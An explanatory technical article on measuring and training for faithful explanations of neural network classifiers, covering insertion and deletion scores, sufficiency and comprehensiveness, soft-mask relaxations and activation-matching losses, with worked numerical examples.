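# Training for faithful explanations with output-based and activation-matching losses

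## What is a faithful explanation, and what can be trained to produce one?

An artificial neural network turns an input, such as a photograph, a loan application or a sentence, into an output, such as a label, a decision or a next word. It does this through millions or billions of small calculations, and people can't read the reason for a particular output directly from them. Explainability research tries to supply that reason in a form people can use, most often by marking the parts of the input that mattered. An explanation is faithful if it reflects what the network actually computed. Researchers long used tests of faithfulness mainly to compare finished explanations, but some now train for faithfulness by turning such a test into a score that an optimisation algorithm can improve by adjusting either the explanation or the network. Below, the predictor is the network whose decisions need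 explaining, and the explainer is the procedure or second network that explains them.

### A small image classifier

A predictor might be a neural network that sorts colour photographs of 100 by 100 pixels into dogs, foxes and cats. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so one photograph is a list of 30,000 numbers. The network passes this list through a series of layers. Each unit in a layer multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the products and applies a simple nonlinear function, often one that replaces negative totals with zero. The results, one per unit, are the layer's activations, and they are the input to the next layer.

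To keep the arithmetic small, suppose that the last inner layer has only four units and that they respond to snow, pointed ears, long whiskers and floppy ears. (Units in real networks seldom have such tidy meanings.) The final layer turns the four activations into one raw score per class, which the field calls a logit:

dog = 2 × snow + 2 × floppy ears
fox = 1 × pointed ears
cat = 1 × long whiskers

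A photograph of a husky in the snow produces the activations (1, 1, 0, 0), and so the logits 2 for dog, 1 for fox and 0 for cat. The softmax function converts logits into probabilities. It raises the number e to the power of each logit and divides by the sum of the results:

p_k = exp(s_k) / Σ_j exp(s_j)

Here s_k is the logit of class k. The model gives the husky a probability of 0.665 for dog, 0.245 for fox and 0.090 for cat. Adding the same amount to all three logits would leave these probabilities unchanged, so a method that increases the dog logit does something slightly different from one that increases the dog probability.

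Training sets the weights by reducing a loss, a single number that is low when the network does well. Classifiers usually use the cross-entropy loss, which for one photograph is minus the logarithm of the probability of the correct label. For the husky it is −ln 0.665, or 0.41. The gradient of the loss is the rate at which the loss changes with each weight, and gradient descent repeatedly moves each weight a small step against its gradient. On the husky photograph, the gradient with respect to the dog logit is 0.665 − 1 = −0.335. The snow unit's activation is 1, so the weight from snow to dog has the same gradient, and a step with a learning rate (step size) of 0.1 raises that weight from 2 to about 2.03. The floppy-ear weight doesn't change because the floppy-ear unit's activation is 0. Training on enough photographs of huskies in snow will therefore teach the network the rule "snow means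 dog", a shortcut that Hanada (2026) uses in *Deep Learning for Physicists* as an example of a misleading pattern in the training data.

Backpropagation computes all these gradients. It works from the loss back towards the input one layer at a time, reusing at each layer what it has just computed. Hanada points out that estimating the gradients of a million-weight network by nudging one weight at a time would take about a million runs of the network, while backpropagation takes one forward and one backward pass. It also computes gradients for things other than weights, including the pixels and anything placed in front of them. All the training methods below depend on this.

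### Faithful and plausible explanations

The most common kind of explanation for an image classifier is an attribution map, which scores how much each input feature mattered to the decision. Suppose one map of the husky photograph highlights the dog's face and another highlights the snow. In this network the dog logit of 2 comes entirely from the snow unit, so the snow map is faithful. The face map is plausible, meaning convincing to people, but not faithful. Most people would take it for a good explanation and the snow map for a bug.

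Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argued that researchers kept conflating plausibility with faithfulness. They gave an invented example of a system that classifies texts and highlights words as its explanation. It highlights random content words when its output is correct and random punctuation marks when its output is wrong. Users soon trust the sensible-looking highlights and distrust the odd ones, so they make better decisions with the system than without it, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the system reached its outputs. Jacovi and Goldberg worry more about a judge who reads an explanation of a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes it for the model's real reasoning. They suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome in that case.

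This matters for training because a loss has to compare the explanation with something. A system trained to imitate explanations written or drawn by people would probably produce plausible ones, but nothing would make them faithful, as Jacovi and Goldberg observe of text generators trained this way. They also rule out human judgement as a measure of faithfulness, because people who could tell whether an explanation was faithful would already understand the model and would not need one. Their argument fails for cases built for the purpose, like the snow classifier, where the weights are simple enough to check. It holds for large networks, so a loss for faithfulness there has to take its target from the predictor's own behaviour.

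Comparing explanation methods with one another does not provide the target either. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of attribution methods, cites a study of six such methods on four tasks. In that study, the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

The phrase "reflects what the network computed" is ambiguous even when an explanation is judged only against the predictor. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, define faithfulness as the extent to which an explanation accurately represents the model's behaviour for a particular input, and show that standard tests of it can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. One test keeps only the highlighted features and checks whether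 the prediction stays the same, while another deletes them and checks whether it changes. They attribute the disagreement to the ambiguity of highlights, which can mean either that these features are enough for the decision or that the decision depends on them. They argue that neither reading is the true one and that the choice must depend on the explanation's purpose. Jacovi and Goldberg had already urged researchers to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, since any explanation short enough to be useful leaves something out.

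Tests of both kinds need something to replace the features they remove, because a classifier with 30,000 inputs cannot run on 12,000. This replacement is called the reference, and it can be black pixels, a blurred copy of the image, the average colour of the data or, for text, a special mask token. The original input is called the clean input, and a version with some features replaced by the reference is called the perturbed input. The insertion score, one of the most common measures, is the predictor's average confidence in its original answer as features are restored to an uninformative image, highest-ranked first.

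### Comparing outputs and comparing activations

If we replace the snow in the husky photograph with plain grey, and the rest of the picture has the same effect as before, the snow unit drops to zero and the activations become (0, 1, 0, 0). The logits for dog, fox and cat become 0, 1 and 0, and the probabilities become 0.212, 0.576 and 0.212. We can measure how much has changed in two ways.

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, compares the outputs. For a probability distribution p and a second distribution q over the same classes it is

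KL(p ‖ q) = Σ_k p_k ln(p_k / q_k)

If p is the clean probabilities and q is the perturbed ones, the dog, fox and cat terms are 0.760, −0.209 and −0.077, which add up to 0.474. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are equal and positive otherwise. It is not symmetric, and swapping p and q gives 0.432 for the same photographs. Papers differ on the order, which is worth checking before comparing their numbers.

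Mean squared error, or MSE, compares the activations. It is the average squared difference between two lists of n numbers:

MSE(a, b) = (1/n) Σ_i (a_i − b_i)²

The vectors (1, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0, 0) differ only in the snow unit, by 1, so their MSE is 1/4 = 0.25. Unlike the KL divergence, MSE works on any numbers, not only probabilities. But it depends on their scale, so a layer will produce large errors just because its activations are large.

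### Four things to train

The researcher chooses, separately from the loss, which numbers gradient descent updates and which stay frozen. Gradients pass through frozen numbers without changing them. In work on faithful explanations, the updated numbers belong to one of four objects.

The most direct thing to train is the attribution map for a single input. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (Zhang and McMillan, 2025) places a mask over one image, with a value for every pixel between 0 (show the reference) and 1 (show the original). It optimises these values by gradient descent, taking 100 steps at each of five mask sizes, and then averages over the five. The classifier's weights stay frozen, and the optimisation starts again for each new image. One version of the method took 1.58 seconds per map on a single graphics card.

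Training can instead update the weights of a separate explainer network. Suhail, Anand and Sethi (2025), in *Activation Matching for Explanation Generation*, train a small autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and expands it again, to output a mask that keeps some pixels and blanks the rest. The predictor, the standard image classifier ResNet-18, is again frozen. An explainer that has learned from many images can in principle produce the mask for a new one in a single pass, but it is a second neural network with errors of its own.

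Another option is to train the predictor itself. Yoshikawa and Iwata (2023), in *Explanation-based Training with Differentiable Insertion/Deletion Metric-aware Regularizers*, leave the explainer's formula unchanged. Their explainers include LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the predictor's outputs around one input, and Grad-CAM, which combines an inner layer's activations according to their gradients. They adjust the predictor's weights so that the maps these formulas produce score better, and include an ordinary cross-entropy term to protect accuracy. The result is a faithful explanation of a changed network. That may be what someone building a classifier wants, but it doesn't explain why the existing classifier called a particular husky a dog.

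The fourth object is a replacement component, a new part that takes over the activations of one layer inside the predictor. The main example is the sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites a layer's activations as a combination of a few learned features and then rebuilds the activations from them. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (Braun, Taylor and colleagues, 2024) inserts one into GPT-2 small, an early language model, at a point where the model carries 768 activations for each word or word fragment. The autoencoder has 46,080 features, and in the three versions the paper analyses most closely, between about 28 and 69 are active at a time. The list of active features serves as the explanation. The language model's weights are frozen, so only the autoencoder learns. Braun and colleagues contrast this with earlier work by Tamkin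 and colleagues, who trained a similar component together with the model around it. That work is partly in the same position as Yoshikawa and Iwata's.

### One formula for two objectives

Whichever object is in training, the loss can ask for the same output, for the same activations or for both. The general form is

L = L_output + β L_activation

L is the total loss that gradient descent reduces. L_output, the output-based objective, depends only on the predictor's final output. It can be, for example, the KL divergence between the clean and perturbed probabilities, or a loss built from the insertion score. L_activation, the activation-matching objective, measures how far the inner activations have moved from their values on the clean input, often as an MSE over one or more layers. The balancing coefficient β ≥ 0 sets the weight of L_activation relative to L_output, and β = 0 leaves only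 L_output.

Published losses implement this outline differently. Suhail and colleagues weight each layer separately and add terms that keep the mask small and smooth. Braun and colleagues average the activation error over the layers after the replaced one and add a penalty that keeps the number of active features low. If the predictor itself is being trained, its clean activations change during training, so the target of the second term changes too.

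Two inputs can produce the same output through different computations, so L_output is not enough on its own. Jacovi and Goldberg list a related assumption behind existing tests of faithfulness, that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way, and leave its validity open. In the snow classifier, suppose a map of the husky photograph keeps the dog's head and replaces the snow with grey, and the edge of the grey area happens to look like a pair of floppy ears. The activations are then (0, 1, 0, 1). The floppy-ear unit adds the 2 that the snow unit used to add, so the logits are still 2, 1 and 0 and the KL divergence is zero, but the MSE between the activations is 0.5. Zhang and McMillan call this pathway rerouting, where the perturbed input reaches the original output through different inner features from those that produced it on the clean input.

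A map that keeps the snow and drops the pointed ears has activations of (1, 0, 0, 0) and gives a dog probability of 0.787 instead of 0.665. Its KL divergence is 0.077 and its MSE is 0.25. With β = 0.1, the map of the head has the lower total loss (0.050 against 0.102), so training would produce the plausible explanation that misses the snow. With β = 1, the map of the snow has the lower total loss (0.327 against 0.500), so training would produce that one instead. The two maps tie at a β of about 0.31.

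## How is an explanation scored by inserting the features it highlights?

The output-based objective in that formula is usually based on a test that researchers first used to grade finished explanations. They use the attribution map to rank an input's features from most to least important. Then they remove or restore the features in that order and record the predictor's confidence after each step. If the map is faithful, the top-ranked features should change the confidence most.

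### Insertion and deletion, step by step

Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, proposed an early version for colour photographs. They divided each image into squares of 9 by 9 pixels, ranked the squares by the map and overwrote them one at a time with random pixel values. If f is the predictor's score for its original class, x_0 the clean input and x_k the input after k squares, their measure for one image is

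AOPC = 1/(L + 1) × Σ_k [f(x_0) − f(x_k)], with k running from 0 to L

AOPC stands for "area over the perturbation curve", and a high value means the score fell quickly. Samek and colleagues stopped after 100 squares, or 15.7% of the image, and included a random ordering of the squares as a baseline. Layer-wise relevance propagation produced the best maps on all three of their image collections. It passes the output score back through the layers and divides it among the pixels. Sebastian Bach, one of the co-authors, had introduced the method in earlier work.

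In *RISE*, Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) introduced the two scores that are now common for images. For deletion, they start from the full image, set the N highest-ranked remaining pixels to zero, record the probability of the original class, and repeat until the image is black. The deletion score is the area under the curve of probability against the fraction of pixels removed, so lower is better. For insertion, they start from a blurred copy and restore N original pixels at a time. The insertion score is also the area under the curve, and higher is better.

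The insertion test was meant to avoid human judgement. Researchers had often checked whether a saliency map's peak fell inside a box that people had drawn around the object. If a network recognises cars by the road beneath them, that check penalises a map that correctly highlights the road.

Yoshikawa and Iwata write the two scores as plain averages over S steps:

insertion = 1/S × Σ_s f(top s features from x, the rest from the reference)

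deletion = 1/S × Σ_s f(top s features from the reference, the rest from x)

Suppose a map ranks the four patches of a photograph in the order A, B, C, D. The predictor gives "dog" a probability of 0.9 on the full image and 0.1 on the reference.

| Patches taken from the top of the ranking | Probability with only these patches shown | Probability with these patches removed |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.1 | 0.9 |
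| A | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| A, B | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| A, B, C | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| A, B, C, D | 0.9 | 0.1 |

The insertion score is (0.2 + 0.6 + 0.8 + 0.9)/4 = 0.625, and the deletion score is (0.7 + 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.1)/4 = 0.325. The algorithm in *RISE* also counts the starting point. With the usual trapezoid rule for the area, it gives 0.525 for insertion and 0.425 for deletion on the same ten probabilities. The AOPC over all four patches is the clean probability minus the average of the last column, or 0.46. Scores from different papers are therefore comparable only if the papers use the same formulas.

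The score of 0.625 also means little without a comparison. The worst possible reading of this map is the ranking D, C, B, A. Showing only D is the same as removing A, B and C, so the last column, read upwards, gives the values for this ranking, which are 0.2, 0.3, 0.7 and 0.9. Their average is 0.525, only 0.1 lower, partly because every ranking ends with the full image and the same value of 0.9. A random ordering is therefore a useful baseline.

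The gaps between real methods can be just as small. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, Petsiuk and colleagues reported these average scores for ResNet-50:

| Method | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.727 | 0.108 |
| LIME | 0.694 | 0.122 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.677 | 0.123 |
| Sliding window | 0.662 | 0.142 |

RISE, introduced in the same paper as the insertion score, runs the predictor on thousands of randomly masked copies of the image and averages the masks, weighting each by the predictor's confidence on that copy. Its maps therefore favour pixels that keep confidence high when other pixels are missing, which is close to what the insertion score rewards. Neither the insertion score nor the deletion score depends on anything inside the network, so a map can score well through pathway rerouting. The scores also can't serve directly as a loss, because the pixel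 ranking they use is not differentiable.

### Sufficiency and comprehensiveness for text

For text, the usual tests take a fixed set of highlighted words, called a rationale. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, collected seven language datasets in which people had marked the passages that support each answer, and defined two scores for a model's own rationales. If m(x) is the probability of the predicted class on the full text, m(r) the probability on the rationale alone and m(x without r) the probability on the remaining words, then

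sufficiency = m(x) − m(r)

comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

If patches A and B in the example were a two-word rationale, its sufficiency would be 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3 and its comprehensiveness 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6. A good rationale has high comprehensiveness and, despite the name, low sufficiency. Either score can be negative. Negative sufficiency means the model was more confident with the rationale alone than with the whole text.

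Many methods score every word instead of choosing a set, so someone has to decide how many of the top-scoring words count as the explanation. DeYoung and colleagues suggest taking as many as people marked on average in that dataset, which makes a test of the model depend partly on how people annotate. Their other option is to compute the score separately for the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words and average the results, much like the AOPC.

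On film reviews, randomly chosen words had a comprehensiveness of 0.058 and a sufficiency of 0.330, while words chosen by LIME had 0.187 and 0.093. Attention weights, which a model uses to combine information from different words, agreed better than LIME with the words people had marked (0.417 against 0.280, where 1 is perfect agreement), but their comprehensiveness was lower, at 0.129. DeYoung and colleagues took this to suggest that attention gives plausible explanations that are not faithful.

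A method could beat chance on one score but not the other. On a dataset of multiple-choice common-sense questions, LIME did better than random words on both sufficiency and comprehensiveness. Words chosen by their gradients did better than random words on comprehensiveness (0.124 against 0.072) but not on sufficiency (0.226 against 0.224).

### What else changes the score

The reference can decide the result. Replacing the snow in the husky photograph with grey lowered the dog probability from 0.665 to 0.212. Replacing it with white may excite the snow unit just as snow does, leaving the probability unchanged. The map that correctly highlights the snow would then score badly on deletion.

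Petsiuk and colleagues used a blurred canvas for insertion and a constant colour for deletion. When they restored pixels onto a plain canvas, the shape of the restored area could mislead the network. For example, an oval region might look like a balloon. A blurred canvas has fewer sharp edges, and it raised the insertion scores of every method they compared. They kept a constant colour for deletion because a good classifier can often fill in a small blurred region from its surroundings. These reasons are sensible, but they mean that the two scores represent missing pixels differently.

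*Making Sense of Dependence* (2022), which introduces the HSIC attribution method, argues for preferring deletion to insertion. Deletion starts from the original image, so its first steps stay close to an input the predictor handles well, while insertion starts from a black image far from the original. This advantage fades along the curve, since deletion also ends at a blank image. The paper reports that sharper maps do better on deletion and more spread-out maps do better on insertion, because a diffuse map brings in useful secondary detail early. It gives this as the reason that RISE, which builds its maps from coarse 7 by 7 masks, leads on insertion and HSIC leads on deletion. If that is right, each score partly measures how blurry the map is.

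The score also depends on the step size and the stopping point. A 224 by 224 image has 50,176 pixels, and restoring them one at a time would take that many runs of the predictor to score one map. Researchers therefore restore pixels in groups, and many stop early. Yoshikawa and Iwata cite papers that count only the top 3.6%, 30% or 50% of pixels, on the grounds that a small part of the image is often enough to determine the class. In the four-patch example, the score was 0.625. With the same map and predictor, restoring two patches at a time gives (0.6 + 0.9)/2 = 0.75, and restoring one at a time but stopping halfway gives (0.2 + 0.6)/2 = 0.4.

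Shanklin and colleagues' general definition allows f to be either a probability or a logit. In the husky photograph, deleting the pointed ears leaves the dog logit at 2 but raises the dog probability from 0.665 to 0.787, because the ears were evidence for "fox". Only a probability-based test would therefore detect an effect. Which is preferable depends on whether the explanation should cover only the evidence for "dog" or also the evidence against its rivals.

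### Inputs the predictor has never seen

A photograph with half its pixels blacked out is unlike the images in an ordinary training set, so if the network's confidence falls, the cause may be either the missing evidence or the unfamiliar input. Nieradzik, Stephani and Keuper (2024), in *Reliable Evaluation of Attribution Maps in CNNs*, point out that a network can mistake a blacked-out area for an extra object, and that its confidence fluctuates along the curve. On one of their example images, deletion and insertion ranked different methods first.

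One remedy is to train a network on the altered images, so that they are no longer unfamiliar to it. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018), called this ROAR, for "remove and retrain". They remove the highest-ranked features from every image, train a new network on the result and measure its accuracy. If the map is good, accuracy should drop more than it does when the same number of features are removed at random. Sarpong and Commey also describe the reverse test, "keep and retrain", which keeps only the top features and checks whether a network can still learn from them.

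Retraining takes a lot of compute. Hooker and colleagues trained five networks for every combination of method and removal level, so comparing ten methods at five levels would take 250 training runs. Retraining also tests a new network instead of the original. If we remove the snow from all the husky photographs and train again, the new network may learn to recognise dogs by their ears and lose hardly any accuracy. ROAR would then give the snow map a poor score, although the original network used only snow. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem, noting that if several features carry the same information, accuracy may not fall until all of them are gone. *GANMEX* (2020), a paper on a different kind of attribution, argues that ROAR measures which features matter in the dataset more than which matter to one particular model. That makes it a poor fit for explaining an existing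 predictor's decisions.

A later protocol, ROAD, avoids retraining by imputing the removed pixels, or filling them with estimates from the pixels around them. This makes the predictor's input smoother than it would be if those pixels were blacked out. But *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports a persistent "blurriness bias" in both ROAR and ROAD, so neither protocol removes the advantage that a map can gain from its smoothness alone.

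Nieradzik and colleagues alter pixels instead of removing them. They use the fast gradient sign method, an adversarial attack that shifts every pixel slightly in the direction that increases the loss and is designed to make the network change its answer. They then restore the original pixels in the order given by the map and measure how quickly the network's confidence returns. Because the shifts are small, the images stay close to real photographs throughout.

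They compared 16 attribution methods on 15 combinations of dataset and network. Their metric ranked the methods more consistently across these combinations than the older scores did, and it was the only one to pass all their checks with deliberately simple baseline maps. SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over several noisy copies of the input, scored best. However, the attack is computed from the same kind of gradient, so the metric may favour maps that are too. A stronger attack gave the same results, but it also uses gradients. In addition, the pixels through which an attacker can most easily mislead a network are not necessarily the ones that led to its original decision.

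In text, deleting words often leaves broken sentences. In *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025) tried both deleting the words outside the rationale and replacing them with a mask token or a random embedding, and got similar sufficiency scores for four language models. This is weak evidence that the choice of reference matters little, since the two kinds of input could be equally unnatural.

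### When the criteria disagree

The tests would not all agree even if missing features were replaced in a better way. Shanklin and colleagues prove this with a small constructed model that has four features, each present or absent, and a score of 20 when all are present. They compare three explanations by sufficiency, comprehensiveness and infidelity, the average squared gap between the score changes predicted from an attribution and the actual changes. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness use each explanation's top two features.

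| Top two features | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| 2 and 3 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

Each explanation gets the better score once because the features interact. Removing feature 1 from the full input lowers the score by 12, far more than removing any other single feature, so an attribution that ranks it first predicts single removals perfectly. But feature 1 has this effect only in combination with other features, and with features 1 and 2 alone, the score is 1 out of 20. The example contains no noise or out-of-distribution inputs, and every number in the table is correct.

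A constructed case doesn't show how often this happens with real networks. Sarpong and Commey cite experiments by Tomsett and colleagues in which popular faithfulness metrics correlated only weakly with each other, and the method one metric ranked highest was often ranked lowest by another. They recommend reporting several metrics along with their disagreements.

Shanklin and colleagues tie the choice of criterion to the explanation's purpose, and sort eight published criteria by the claim each one tests. Infidelity tests whether an attribution's values predict changes in the model's score. Insertion belongs with sufficiency, which tests whether the highlighted features are enough to produce the decision. The AOPC and deletion belong with comprehensiveness, which tests whether the decision depends on those features. A researcher who optimises one map for both insertion and deletion is therefore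 using it to support two different claims.

Shanklin and colleagues consider the notice that US lenders must send when they refuse credit, stating the principal reasons. Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed a procedure that compares the applicant with an approved reference applicant and divides the difference in score among the factors. Shanklin and colleagues imagine an applicant with a short credit history and high use of available credit, which together add 4 to the model's score for default risk but add nothing separately. Late payments add 3, and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The procedure splits the joint effect into 2 and 2, so a notice with room for two reasons names late payments and inquiries. But correcting either the credit history or the credit use would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either of the named factors. If the figure for credit use was a clerical error,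 the applicant would have no reason from the notice to check it. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the purpose of the notice supports using a reference applicant near the approval threshold, but does not settle how to treat joint effects.

### Does good sufficiency mean a useful explanation?

Kamp and colleagues tested whether sufficiency can reveal more about a rationale than its rank among others. They measured the sufficiency of human-marked rationales from six datasets for four language models of 110 to 160 million parameters. They then trained the models with an extra loss term that pushed attention towards the marked words. If low sufficiency values identify informative rationales, training with those rationales should help the models most.

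They found little sign of this. The extra term improved average performance in six to eight of 14 task versions, depending on the model. Its clearest success was a 14% rise in performance for BERT, a widely used language model, on recognising arguments about unfamiliar topics. Across datasets, the correlation between sufficiency and improvement was never significant. The strongest, −0.49 for BERT, came from only six data points.

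Kamp and colleagues compared the tenth of texts with the highest sufficiency values, where the marked words alone supported the answer least, with the tenth that had the lowest. Contrary to their expectation, the models' predictions were more often correct overall in the group with the highest values. The researchers conclude that the score mostly captures how the surrounding words interact with the rationale, and they propose calling it "contextual impact" instead.

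Part of this pattern may come from the formula. They illustrate sufficiency with the probability of the correct label, and m(x) − m(r) can never exceed m(x). If a model gives the correct label a probability of 0.1 on the full text, sufficiency cannot exceed 0.1, while a probability of 0.95 allows values up to 0.95. Large values can therefore occur only on texts that the model classified correctly and confidently. This doesn't affect the ranking of several explanations of one prediction, because m(x) is the same for all of them, but it makes average sufficiency hard to compare between datasets or models.

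## How does an insertion score become a loss that gradients can follow?

Scores such as sufficiency are hard to compare between datasets, but training only requires comparing slightly different explanations of the same prediction, and the insertion score is good enough for that. But gradient descent also requires a direction in which to move each feature's score, and the insertion formula doesn't provide one because it uses those scores only to rank the features.

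### Why a ranking gives no gradient

Suppose an attribution map gives the patches A, B, C and D of a photograph the scores φ = (0.9, 0.5, 0.3, 0.1). At step s = 1, the insertion test shows A and replaces the other three patches with the reference, so the mask is (1, 0, 0, 0). Raising B's score from 0.5 to 0.51 doesn't change the order of the patches, so the mask, the perturbed image and the predictor's probability stay the same, and the gradient with respect to B's score is zero. The gradient is zero for every patch and every s unless two scores tie. When B's score passes 0.9, the mask jumps to (0, 1, 0, 0) and the probability jumps with it.

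Four patches have only 24 possible orders, so the insertion score can take at most 24 values however finely we adjust φ. The score is constant around almost every φ, so its gradient there is zero and gradient descent leaves φ unchanged.

Backpropagation multiplies the rates at which the probability changes with the image, the image changes with the mask, and the mask changes with the scores. The predictor is differentiable with respect to the pixels, and blending a pixel with the reference is simple arithmetic, but the mask's rate of change with the scores is zero, which makes the whole product zero. Researchers have fixed this by replacing the hard mask of zeros and ones with a soft mask, whose values can lie anywhere in between. Such a smooth substitute is called a relaxation.

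### A soft step in place of a cut

Yoshikawa and Iwata begin with an equivalent way to write the mask. Their method, ID-ExpO, shows a pixel at step s if its score is at least the s-th largest in the map. That rule is a step function of the score, and they replace it with a sigmoid, a curve that rises smoothly from 0 to 1:

r = σ(T × (φ − t_s)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

The threshold t_s lies midway between the s-th and the (s + 1)-th largest scores, and T sets how steep the curve is. For insertion, each pixel becomes r times the original plus (1 − r) times the reference. Deletion swaps these two weights.

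With the four patches and s = 1, the threshold is (0.9 + 0.5)/2 = 0.7. Yoshikawa and Iwata set T separately for each map, as the inverse of the average gap between neighbouring distinct scores. The scores span 0.8 with three gaps, so the average gap is 0.267 and T is 3.75. For A, T × (φ − t_s) is 3.75 × 0.2 = 0.75, which gives a weight of 0.68. B, C and D get 0.32, 0.18 and 0.10. The predictor therefore receives patch A at about two-thirds strength and fainter versions of the rest. Raising B's score to 0.51 moves the threshold to 0.705, B's weight from 0.321 to 0.325 and A's weight from 0.679 to 0.675. These small changes affect the predictor's output, so backpropagation can measure their effect.

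The value of T is a compromise, as the same map shows at other settings:

| T | Weight of A | Weight of B | Weight of C | Weight of D | Rate at which B's weight changes with its score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.375 | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.05 |
| 3.75 | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.41 |
| 30 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| Infinite (hard mask) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A high T gives nearly the same image as the real test, but hardly any gradient. A low T blends all four patches about equally, so the loss no longer depends much on the ranking. Yoshikawa and Iwata chose their rule to keep the weights away from 0 and 1. The rule also makes the weights independent of the map's scale, which is useful when the scores can come from explainers as different as LIME and Grad-CAM. If we multiply every score by ten, T falls to a tenth and the weights don't change.

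The rule works less well when one score is very large. For φ = (10, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1), T is only 0.30. At s = 2, the second and third patches get weights of 0.504 and 0.496, so the mask barely separates the patch it should show from the one it should hide.

The loss built on these masks also differs from the insertion score in using logarithms, which Yoshikawa and Iwata chose for numerical stability:

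L_ins = −1/S × Σ_s ln f(soft insertion image at step s)

Here f is the probability of the class being explained. In the earlier four-patch example, the insertion probabilities were 0.2, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9. Raising any of them by 0.01 adds the same amount to the insertion score, but it changes the logarithmic loss more than four times as much at 0.2 as at 0.9. Training with the logarithmic loss therefore gives the most weight to the steps with the lowest probability, which are usually the early ones, when most of the image is still the reference.

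Yoshikawa and Iwata tried three losses for deletion. The first averages ln f(deleted), the log of the probability after deletion. The second averages −ln(1 − f(deleted)), as in ordinary training against a wrong label. The third averages −ln(f(x)/f(deleted)), which also pushes up the probability on the clean input x. They kept the third, which gave the best balance between accuracy and the two scores on six tabular datasets, with LIME as the explainer. The extra push matters only because they train the predictor. With a frozen predictor, f(x) is a constant, and the third loss has the same gradient as the first.

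Gradients flow back through the soft mask to the attribution scores, then through the explainer's formula to the predictor's weights. Yoshikawa and Iwata report better insertion and deletion scores after this training than after ordinary fine-tuning in most of their settings. They calculate those scores with hard masks, so the improvement is not just an effect of softening the masks.

### Softening the sort itself

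The sigmoid gives each patch a weight but doesn't fix how much of the image the weights reveal in total. In the example, the weights for s = 1 add up to 1.28 patches instead of one. In *Learn to Rank*, Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues (2026) train an explainer network for a frozen image classifier. They avoid the mismatch in total weight by relaxing the sorting step with the Gumbel-Sinkhorn algorithm.

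For N regions of the image, the method first sets N target values, evenly spaced from 1 down to 1/N. It then fills an N by N table with the negative squared distance between each region's score and each target, adds random noise so that training tries different orders, and divides by a temperature τ. Next, it exponentiates the entries and repeatedly rescales the rows and columns until each sums to 1. Each entry then gives one region's share of one rank. To get the soft mask for the top k, the method adds up each region's shares of the first k ranks.

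For two regions and no noise, we can solve this by hand. The targets are 1 and 0.5, and A's share of first place works out as

w = σ((φ_A − φ_B) / (2τ))

With scores of 0.9 and 0.5 and τ = 0.1, this equals σ(2) = 0.88. For two features, the soft step gives the same formula if T = 1/τ, since its threshold lies halfway between their scores. The two methods differ once there are three or more features. Because every rank's shares add up to 1, the weights in a Sinkhorn mask for the top k add up to k, so the mask reveals the right amount of the image at every step.

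To rank every pixel in a 224 by 224 image, the table would need about 2.5 billion entries. Schinagl and colleagues therefore rank the squares of a grid with 7 to 28 squares on a side, and run the predictor at only 16 points along each curve. More points brought little gain. The grid's size and position vary at random during training, partly because a mask that could set each pixel freely might exploit fine patterns that the classifier is sensitive to.

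### Nested masks: Ensemble Quantile Optimization

Zhang and McMillan avoid sorting during training altogether. Their method, Ensemble Quantile Optimization or EQO, optimises the masks first and derives the ranking from them afterwards. It is the method described earlier that works on one image at a time, and its five masks retain 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the image. For a mask α that should replace a fraction q of the P pixels, the loss is

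L(α) = −z(α × x + (1 − α) × R) + λ × |Σ_p α[p] − (1 − q) × P|

Here z is the logit of the predictor's original class, x the clean input and R the reference. The first term raises the logit, and the second penalises a mask whose total weight is above or below the target area. Without the area penalty, the mask could show the whole image. At Zhang and McMillan's default λ of 0.1, a mask that is 100 pixels too large incurs a penalty of 10, which is large compared with typical logits. (They write β for λ, but here β is the balancing coefficient for activation matching.)

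The real insertion test never takes a pixel away once it has restored it, so each mask has to contain the smaller ones. EQO ensures this by optimising what each mask adds to the next smaller one, instead of optimising the mask directly:

1. Start with the smallest mask, which retains 10% of the image, and run 100 gradient steps on it.
2. For the next size, hold the finished mask fixed and optimise an increment δ that adds to it.
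3. After every gradient step, clip each value of δ to the range from 0 to 1 minus the finished mask's value there. Zhang and McMillan call this a projection. The lower limit means that no pixel loses weight, and the upper limit means that none exceeds 1.
4. Repeat for the remaining sizes, and average all the masks into one attribution map.

A version with four patches and three mask sizes, with made-up values, looks like this:

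| Mask | A | B | C | D | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target area 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Target area 2 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 | 2 |
| Target area 3 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 3 |
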